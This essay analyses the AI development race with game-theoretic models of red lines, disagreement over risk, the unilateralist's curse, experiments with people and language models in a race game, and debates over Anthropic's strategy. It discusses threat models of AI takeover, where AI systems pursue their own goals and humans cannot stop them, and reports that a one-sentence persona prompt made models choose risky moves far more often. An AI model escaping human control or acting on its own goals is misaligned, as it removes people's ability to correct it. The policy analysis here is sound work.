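Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow, but it also makes it less dangerous to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. In one illustration, each developer sees only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If time is in years, they can still agree to stop together when detection takes more than about 28 months on average, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. When detection takes between about 7 and 28 months, each prefers to wait for the other, so neither stops. Below about 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile.

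So little trust can be enough in the illustration because it assumes an extreme danger, equivalent to a 63 percent chance of disaster in one year of racing. The exact times matter less than the possibility that a moderate improvement in monitoring destroys an agreement that a larger improvement would strengthen.

### What the models leave out

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research advances on its own, so neither developer can speed it up by spending more or save money by relying on its rival's work. Real developers can do both. If safety research is expensive and benefits everyone, each developer has reason to leave it to the other, and safety may advance more slowly than either would like.

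The model also assumes that developers know exactly where the threshold is and agree on how dangerous it is to pass it. Anthropic's trouble applying its own threshold to Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that this is a strong assumption. There are only two developers in the model, with the same top speed, so no newcomer can upset an agreement between them. The model also leaves out the possibility that a single breakthrough decides the race, which would make a short secret lead far more valuable. Finally, it treats every disaster as final, so developers can't learn from smaller ones.

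### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can watch and answer a rival. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. They also earned points in each round:

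| | The rival chooses safe | The rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| This player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| This player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

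A winner or tied player could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, reaching a maximum, p, for a player who chose unsafe in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han set p at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs.

If two players always choose safe, they tie, and each earns an average of 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. If both always choose unsafe, they also tie, but each faces the full risk p and earns an average of (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2), or (1 − p) × 68. Both players therefore earn more by always choosing unsafe when p is below 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent.

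This threshold compares two players who behave alike. It does not show when one of them gains by behaving differently. Someone who always chooses unsafe against an always-safe rival wins the prize and earns (1 − p) × 121.6 on average, while the rival gets 5.4. If players could choose only between these two strategies, the three risk levels would create two of the games from the previous section:

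| Maximum risk p | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

In the assurance game with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player would need to be 68 percent confident that the other would play safe before doing the same. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, 3 percent confidence would be enough.

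People's behaviour changed much less than it should have, given these numbers. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the data did not support this. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

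One explanation is that players could change their minds every round. Against a rival who always chose safe, a player could finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize by choosing unsafe just once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, this would raise the player's average earnings from 59 to about 103, with less than a 7 percent chance of a setback. Players therefore had a strong incentive to commit a small breach, even where reckless play was unattractive.

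A rival's most recent choice was the best predictor of a player's next one. After a rival chose unsafe, the odds that a player would also choose unsafe were more than twice as high, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50 to about 70 percent. This is consistent with players responding to unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves, but it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next.

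The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. After a player had chosen unsafe, the pattern if anything reversed, with players who were ahead taking more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han found the effects of a rival's choices and of race position by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so both effects need to be tested on new data.

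The game also differs from an AI catastrophe because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who finished behind could not suffer one. A losing player could therefore take risks almost freely until they caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, and in the disasters that red lines are meant to prevent, a reckless laggard that gets ahead endangers everyone. People might be more careful than they were in the game if their choices could ruin both players, or less careful if most of the loss fell on strangers.

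### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

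Even a model with an average similar to people's did not play like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People's games fell into all 11, while most models' games fell into only a few. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games, and all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns that began with both players choosing safe.

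The models also differed in what they responded to. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, and Claude Sonnet 5 was similar. For GPT-5-nano, a rival's last move was a poor predictor, and the gap between the players mattered much more. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the level of risk.

Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and almost never when it was high. These choices roughly fit the payoffs, since two players who both choose unsafe score slightly better than two who both hold back when the maximum risk is 10 percent, and much worse when it is 60 or 90 percent. But a model playing a copy of itself has an easier problem than a developer facing a rival, because the two copies will usually reason in the same way.

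Careful play doesn't show that a model understands the game or values safety. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model to act as a more risk-tolerant executive also raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer using such a model for strategic advice could get either a cautious or a reckless answer by changing one sentence in the instructions.

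### A rule that makes progress visible

Suppose the yearly risk is 6 percent in the example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and each developer keeps its new models private for a year. A rule that only forbids passing the safety threshold would fail, because each developer would gain by racing in secret. If a second rule required developers to report their internal capabilities every three months, the delay in discovering a breach would be well below the eight-month limit, and the first rule could be self-enforcing.

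At a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, reporting would not be enough, because developers would rather race even if they could see everything their rivals did. A fine would have to exceed two and a half years of current profit to make pacing the better choice.

Before the race begins, visibility also gives developers little basis for knowing what to expect. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, yet they chose the unsafe option more often than not. They had no agreed rule and could not communicate. An experiment could separate the effect of an agreed limit from that of visibility by giving some pairs a limit and hiding the players' choices from each other in other pairs.

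A reporting rule also needs an enforcer, since a developer that plans to race in secret has an incentive to understate its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Four large developers opened their internal models to outsiders for the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participation was voluntary, however, and a developer with something to hide could presumably have refused.

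## Developers who disagree about the danger

Two developers who are equally keen to avoid a disaster can still act differently if one thinks crossing a red line carries a 5 percent risk of disaster and the other thinks the risk is 20 percent. Both satisfy premise 3 of the argument from self-interest, since both believe that crossing is dangerous.

In the worked example with two developers and one red line, the developer that estimates the risk at 5 percent crosses the line regardless of what its rival does. The developer that estimates it at 20 percent would rather hold back if its rival did too, but crosses if it expects its rival to cross. The first developer's optimism therefore leads both to cross, and by their own estimates both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

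The worried developer holds back only if it is more than 37 percent confident that its rival will too, so it may go ahead even if it isn't sure that the rival is an optimist.

### The unilateralist's curse

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is too optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. They assumed that every party cares only about the common good, so the problem they found would remain even if developers bore all the harm from a disaster.

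Suppose a step is too dangerous to take, and each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one takes the step. In general, with N parties that each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten developers it rises to 65 percent.

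In this model, each party's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, which is as likely to make the estimate too low as too high. The average of the estimates tends to be about right, but whether anyone takes the step depends on the highest one. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

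Competition makes the unilateralist's curse worse. In the model, the other four parties only suffer the consequences of one party's mistake, but in an assurance game they also have reason to follow that party.

A party can partly correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate of a step's value before taking it. It should consider what the step is probably worth if every other party has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, the typical error in an estimate and the typical variation in the true value of steps are both 1. If only one party can take the step, it should go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0, but with four parties, each should wait for an estimate above 1. If the true value is −1, this stricter rule cuts the chance that somebody takes the step from about 50 percent to 9 percent. The rule works only if all four parties adopt it, and a company that adopts it alone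 may just let a rival go first.

The 41 percent figure also depends on developers making their mistakes independently. But developers hire from one another, read the same research and run similar tests. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance that any of them takes a wrong step would fall to 10 percent, but all five would take it together.

### What developers and researchers estimate

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, said in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and even a US president could no longer stop them. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. A week later, in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano*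 (2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" and thought it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

Other public estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists several, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists more.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover within a year |
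| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | August 2026 | 10–20% | AI catastrophe, no date |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Reported in September 2026 | About 20% | AI catastrophe, no date |
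| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Reported in August 2025 | Under 0.01% | AI catastrophe, no date |

These people are not all answering the same question. A 10 percent risk within one year is far more alarming than the same risk within ten, and some of them count a loss of control that leaves people alive. The numbers also look more precise than they are. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures. This is a good reason to distrust any one figure, including LeCun's very low one. But developers still have to decide whether to go ahead, and they will rely on some judgement of the danger even if they don't put a number on it.

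In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one form of the question, which 1,321 people answered. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, so a minority were much more worried than the rest. For the same paper, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question, and their median was about 50 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, but the difference shows how much the estimates depend on who answers.

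Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the AI Impacts survey for wording its questions in a way that encourages alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent who finished the survey was asked about such outcomes in two different ways. Across four versions of the question, the median answer was 5 percent three times and 10 percent once. The result therefore doesn't depend on one badly worded question, though all four versions could share the same slant.

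*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the survey as evidence of a "broad consensus" that AI catastrophe is a serious threat. It notes that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The other 62 percent put the chance lower. They may agree that the danger deserves attention and still disagree about whether a particular step is worth the risk.

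If five company heads were picked at random from the researchers surveyed, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one put the risk at 5 percent or less. In the worked example, a head with that estimate would cross the red line whatever the others did.

### Why optimists may end up in front

People who think a technology is too dangerous tend not to build it, so the heads of AI companies tend to be less worried than researchers as a whole. Suppose ten researchers could each lead an AI company, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, an average of 13.6 percent. If the three most worried decline, the average among the other seven is 5.1 percent, although nobody has changed their estimate.

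When a worried researcher resigns, the company has one fewer person to argue for caution from the inside. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned to warn the public that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

Those who stay have a motive to believe that the danger is manageable, since their salaries, shares and years of work depend on it. In the worked example, crossing a red line alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 13 percent, so a developer whose honest estimate was 15 percent would only have to deceive itself by about two points to justify crossing.

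Anthropic fits this theory poorly. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising advanced AI, said senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates are also well above the median in the 2023 survey. VandeHei and Allen note that some critics think the warnings are hype meant to raise the company's value, but Coxon said executives express more fear in private than in the press. If Coxon is right, the executives' public estimates understate how worried they are.

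Selection may instead favour people who are confident about their own company. Someone could put the total danger from AI at 20 percent, but expect rivals to cause nearly all of it and think their own next model adds less than one percentage point. They might then cross a red line despite being very worried about AI, because that decision depends on the added risk. Public estimates of the total danger reveal little about this added risk.

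### Replacing private judgement with a shared threshold

Drink-driving laws deal with a similar disagreement. Hardly any driver wants to crash, but people disagree about how safely they can drive after three glasses of wine, and the most confident ones drive home. A legal limit on blood alcohol replaces each driver's opinion with a measurement.

Red lines could let AI developers check a step against a threshold they had all accepted, instead of each deciding whether it was safe enough. This would work only if the threshold were clear enough to recognise. Bostrom and colleagues describe this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". LeCun could comply while still thinking the danger negligible, just as a driver can obey the alcohol limit while thinking it too strict.

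A shared decision can also be much more accurate than separate ones, because a majority vote follows the middle estimate instead of the most optimistic one. Suppose the five developers vote on the dangerous step, and each still has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least three make the mistake is less than 1 percent, compared with a 41 percent chance that at least one does.

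Scientists have sometimes accepted a collective decision of this kind. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

A red line still serves a purpose when developers disagree about the danger, even if they all sincerely want to avoid disaster. But the disagreement also makes the line harder to keep without enforcement. Signing an agreement does not change an optimist's estimate, so a developer that estimates the risk at 5 percent in the worked example will still cross the line unless it expects a penalty larger than its gain of 2.5. The worried developer will hold back as long as it knows the optimist will too. Since regulators cannot reliably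 tell which developer is which, the penalty would have to apply to both.

The optimistic developer has a reason to accept such a penalty, because it expects a payoff of 2.5 if both developers cross the line and 6 if the penalty keeps both from crossing. Developers whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of four can therefore want the same enforced rule.

### Refusals, mistakes and vetoes

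Some optimists would still refuse to sign. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each developer, as in the example of deadlock, a developer that saw a 5 percent risk would expect 2.5 from a race and would narrowly prefer the enforced line. One that saw a 1 percent risk would expect 3.5 from a race and would refuse. If nobody could make it comply, its refusal could also lead the others to abandon restraint.

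National laws can recreate this problem between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every party obeys its own country's law, the country with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it. If five countries each had a capable developer, their national red lines could then fail in the same way as five developers' private judgements.

The shared threshold could also be wrong. If governments base it on a safety test that misses an important danger, every developer will rely on the same mistake. A lenient line may even be worse than none, because a developer that would have held back on its own judgement may treat permission as proof of safety. Private disagreement provides some protection, since a worried developer can notice what others have missed, but its warning helps only if someone acts on it.

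If the most worried party drew the line, the opposite error would be more likely, and safe steps could be blocked. Suppose a step is safe and beneficial, each of five parties has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, and all five must approve. The chance that at least one blocks it is 41 percent. A majority vote would reduce this error, too, to less than 1 percent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as a possible example. If the step was a model that could speed up medical research, blocking it would harm patients.

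If only parties able to take the step may vote, those who never developed the ability because they thought it too dangerous have no say. Letting only the leading developers set the threshold would therefore favor optimists about the danger. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the step would affect, but they leave the question open. They also suggest excluding any party that would ignore the result.

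*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole argument on the grounds that people who acted without wider consent have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential to authority that some excess of independent action helped balance that deference.

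History is also a poor guide to steps that could cause extinction, because no one would be left to record the failure. The objection is stronger against red lines that forbid steps whose harm people could notice and reverse, because everyone may learn more from letting a few optimists try than from holding a vote.

### Whether evidence is bringing estimates together

Several people who were already worried grew more worried in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that recent events had led him to expect enormous changes within months instead of years. Concern is also common outside this group. Sandle (2026), in *AI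 researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

People can agree that developers should slow down without agreeing about the risk. Christiano wants OpenAI and Anthropic to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months. He conceded that few people share this view. If people who are already worried become more worried while sceptics don't change their minds, estimates of the risk will move further apart.

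Part of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming at all. Christiano thinks that if developers do not slow down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and significantly more than a 10 percent risk of a takeover. If nearly all of that risk comes from superintelligence, he must think superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30 percent of the time. Newport thinks superintelligence, if it is possible, is "many, many key technical innovations" away. Someone who accepted Christiano's 30 percent but saw only a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within the year would put the risk of a takeover at 0.3 percent.

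New capabilities can help settle that part of the dispute. The mathematical results came after Newport wrote, and they are evidence against his confident view that today's methods have far to go, although proving theorems is very different from seizing power. It is much harder to learn in advance whether people could control a superintelligence. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of making such control possible.

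Developers can come to act alike without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Suppose both developers in the worked example see a warning sign that is three times as likely to appear if crossing would lead to disaster as if crossing would be safe. By Bayes' rule, the optimist's estimate rises from 5 to about 14 percent and the worried developer's from 20 to 43 percent. Their estimates are now further apart in percentage points, but neither developer gains by crossing alone, so an unenforced red line could work. It would be fragile, because the former optimist would need to be 94 percent confident that its rival would hold back in order to hold back itself.

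That calculation assumes that both developers agree on what the warning sign means. Häggström describes the takeover that Christiano fears as a far larger version of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so he treats the incident as a sign of what could come. Newport blames the break-in on recklessness. If he thinks that recklessness would have led to a break-in whether or not superintelligence is near, the incident gives him no reason to raise his estimate.

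## The argument that careful developers must stay ahead

A developer that fears a catastrophe more than its rivals do may cross a red line because of that fear. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this developer does.
- Some of the others who could build it are less careful.
- Whoever is in front has the most influence over safety research, industry practice and policy.
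- A careful developer that stops therefore makes the world less safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, states this argument most clearly. In a February rewrite of the policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It said that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety work. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

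People apply the same reasoning to countries. American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more hopeful version of the argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A careful developer publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract talented staff, which pressures rivals to match those practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always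 take more interest in the practice. He insists that the Race to the Top is different from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

### Fear of catastrophe as a reason to cross

If a developer fears a catastrophe but distrusts its rivals, caring more about the world can make it more likely to cross a red line. The argument from self-interest assumes that this fear will make it hold back.

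In the worked example with a 20 percent risk of disaster, a developer needed to be more than 37 percent confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. Falling behind was worth 2 in that example, mostly because of lost business. If the developer also thinks its rival would use the lead badly, and so values falling behind at −6, it needs to be more than 69 percent confident. A developer that minds only the lost business will therefore hold back if it sees an even chance that its rival will, while the more public-spirited developer will cross the red line.

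An assurance game can fail in this way because of what each developer believes about the other, and those beliefs may be biased. Zarkesh (2026), the author of *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned about three months before writing the letter. He thinks the company's leaders are sincere and credits them with real sacrifices, such as delaying their next large training run. But he argues that a company that justifies its speed by distrusting its competitors has an incentive to keep distrusting them, because a more favorable view would make its speed harder to defend. He says he did not see how far this had affected his own thinking until he left. This is one person's testimony, but the incentive he describes would affect any developer that justifies its speed this way.

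Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, doubts that better coordination would solve the problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says the race doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see one developer's pause as an opportunity. But that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where every rival gains by crossing a red line while the others hold back. His point is stronger if those companies would also reject a pause that bound everyone, which would make the game closer to deadlock. A careful developer would then be right to distrust them, and reassurance would not help.

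### Whether one more developer speeds up the race

Even if somebody will build powerful AI anyway, the timing matters. Amodei grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He wrote in September that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By his reasoning, a developer that brings those capabilities forward by a year may do serious harm.

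Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race significantly. He says it has advanced the technology, put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI, and helped Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on AI capabilities, then planned to stay near the front without speeding anyone up, and eventually came to want faster progress towards self-improving AI. The size of Anthropic's effect is uncertain because nobody can observe an AI industry without it.

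Suppose a careful developer is racing one careless rival, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful developer finishes first and 20 percent if the rival does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 12.5 percent, compared with 20 percent if the careful developer drops out. The careful developer should therefore stay in the race, unless its presence makes both developers rush enough to add more than 7.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

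In general, let *w* be the careful developer's chance of finishing first, *c* the risk if it does, *r* the risk if the rival does, and *a* the risk that its presence adds. Staying makes the world safer only if

a < w(r − c)

The right side is zero if the careful developer is no safer than its rival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this is the case. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If so, it makes no difference who finishes first. Amodei believes people can build AI safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

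### Everyone has a worse rival

If five developers differ in how careful they are, four of them can truthfully say that another is less careful. The fifth can say so too if it misjudges itself. One company that is reckless, or that the others merely believe is reckless, can therefore give all the others a reason to keep developing AI.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares, posting as So8res, calls this argument the standard excuse of AI company leaders, who say that they can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. They can't all be the safest. Suppose two equally careful developers have even odds of winning, and each puts the risk from its own AI at 5 percent and from the other's at 20 percent. Each will accept up to 7.5 percentage points of extra risk to stay in the race, although which of them wins makes no difference to anyone's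 safety.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's rivals share its fears. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Zarkesh says that as competitors came to share Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work was harmful.

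Companies that share a fear may still differ in how carefully they act. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic's models are "obviously" less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday use. But whether the careful developer should stay in the race depends on the size of the difference. If the risk from the rival in the example were 8 percent instead of 20, the careful developer should stay only if it added less than 1.5 percentage points of danger to the race.

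A careful developer would also have less reason to race if reckless companies were too incompetent to keep up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies that cut corners often stay competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and downplayed them, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants of their industries. For AI, they cite a headline from July 2025, when Musk's company xAI won a US Defense Department contract while the most advanced version of its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

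These cases show that recklessness does not reliably ruin a company. They are weaker evidence that it helps a company catch up, because Volkswagen and Boeing were already very large before they acted recklessly. The Hugging Face break-in delayed OpenAI, but the company remained one of the leading AI developers.

The reply also supports part of the argument for staying ahead, because it means a careful developer can't count on careless ones to fail. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think any of the developers are careful. They say that the more cautious companies are "still reckless" and that Anthropic benefits from observers who judge it relative to other companies.

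### Leading the race or coming second

Anthropic once said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, listed the remark among his complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply from October. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the episode better, but said the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company pursuing it is at the frontier. In November he added that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. These statements are compatible, since a company can be at the frontier without being first.

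The earlier example can include this influence. Let *i* be the amount by which the careful developer's example reduces the risk from its rival. Staying then makes the world safer if

a < w(r − c) + (1 − w)i

The first term on the right is the benefit of finishing first, and the second is the benefit of having reduced the risk from a rival that finishes first instead. Suppose that being in the lead gives the careful developer a 70 percent chance of finishing first and enough influence to cut the rival's risk by 4 points. Being in second place lowers that chance to 30 percent and halves the developer's influence.

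| | Leading | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing first | 70% | 30% |
| Cut in the rival's risk | 4 points | 2 points |
| Benefit of finishing first | 10.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Benefit of influence | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Most added risk worth accepting | 11.7 points | 5.9 points |

With these numbers, influence does slightly more good from second place, even though it is only half as strong, because the rival is more likely to finish first. Nearly all the advantage of leading comes from the chance to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and Amodei says the race to the top is not about that. Different numbers could reverse the result, for example if a leader had far more influence over governments, whose laws affect every rival. But a developer that wants only to set an example needs a reason to lead instead of following closely. Amodei's essay gives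 a different reason to lead, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and that its example pulls other companies into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's "top" in safety practices is still "woefully inadequate", and because a company can improve its rivals' practices from second place. He presents Amodei as admitting that Anthropic is racing, but Amodei admits only that being ahead speeds up the field, though it is hard to see how a company could stay ahead without racing.

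Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends mainly on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. If ordinary diligence is enough, spreading diligent habits could justify somewhat faster development. If safety requires discoveries that nobody has made, better habits will help less and the lost time will matter more.

### How far safety practices have spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also began using classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy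 is deeply flawed, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

*Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's business and its safety mission, points out that pressure from regulators could have led Anthropic and its rivals to adopt similar frameworks, so the similarity does not prove that the rivals copied Anthropic. Imitation is the more plausible explanation for the frameworks that appeared within months of Anthropic's. It is less convincing for later ones, because leading developers pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to set their own thresholds.

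The idea of such a framework also came partly from outside the industry. Karnofsky says that in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he worked with METR to develop it and pitch it to companies. A developer still had to adopt one first, and it may have needed to be a serious competitor for the others to care. But METR, an independent organisation with no models of its own, also helped to spread the practice.

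The practices that have spread are mostly ones that companies can adopt without much burden. Anthropic says it introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost, but that one company may be unable to meet the requirements Anthropic had envisaged for more capable models. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do. He hopes companies will adopt more measures that "don't slow them down", which laws can then make compulsory. He does not think governments have come close to requiring a pause under particular conditions.

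This limits how much a race to the top can strengthen red lines. A rival may copy a classifier because it costs little and reassures customers. But respecting a red line on self-improving AI could mean a developer giving up its most valuable research, and appealing to a few job candidates who ask about the red line is unlikely to make up for that loss.

Anthropic's influence can also weaken other companies' commitments. Williams and Freund worry that those companies will use its new policy as an excuse to do less. Mowshowitz suggests that the recruits' reports may also give other companies a false impression of a safety practice's importance, because candidates may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic.

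### Stopping for good or pausing to see who follows

The writer Scott Alexander defends careful developers that stay in the race, although he would prefer a global pause lasting decades. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that if governments can't agree on a global pause, the leading careful companies should pause together for as long as their joint lead over the careless ones lasts. They should use that time for alignment research, with the help of models just short of superintelligence, and release their own superintelligence just before the others catch up. A careful company that had already stopped development would have no lead to use. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause.

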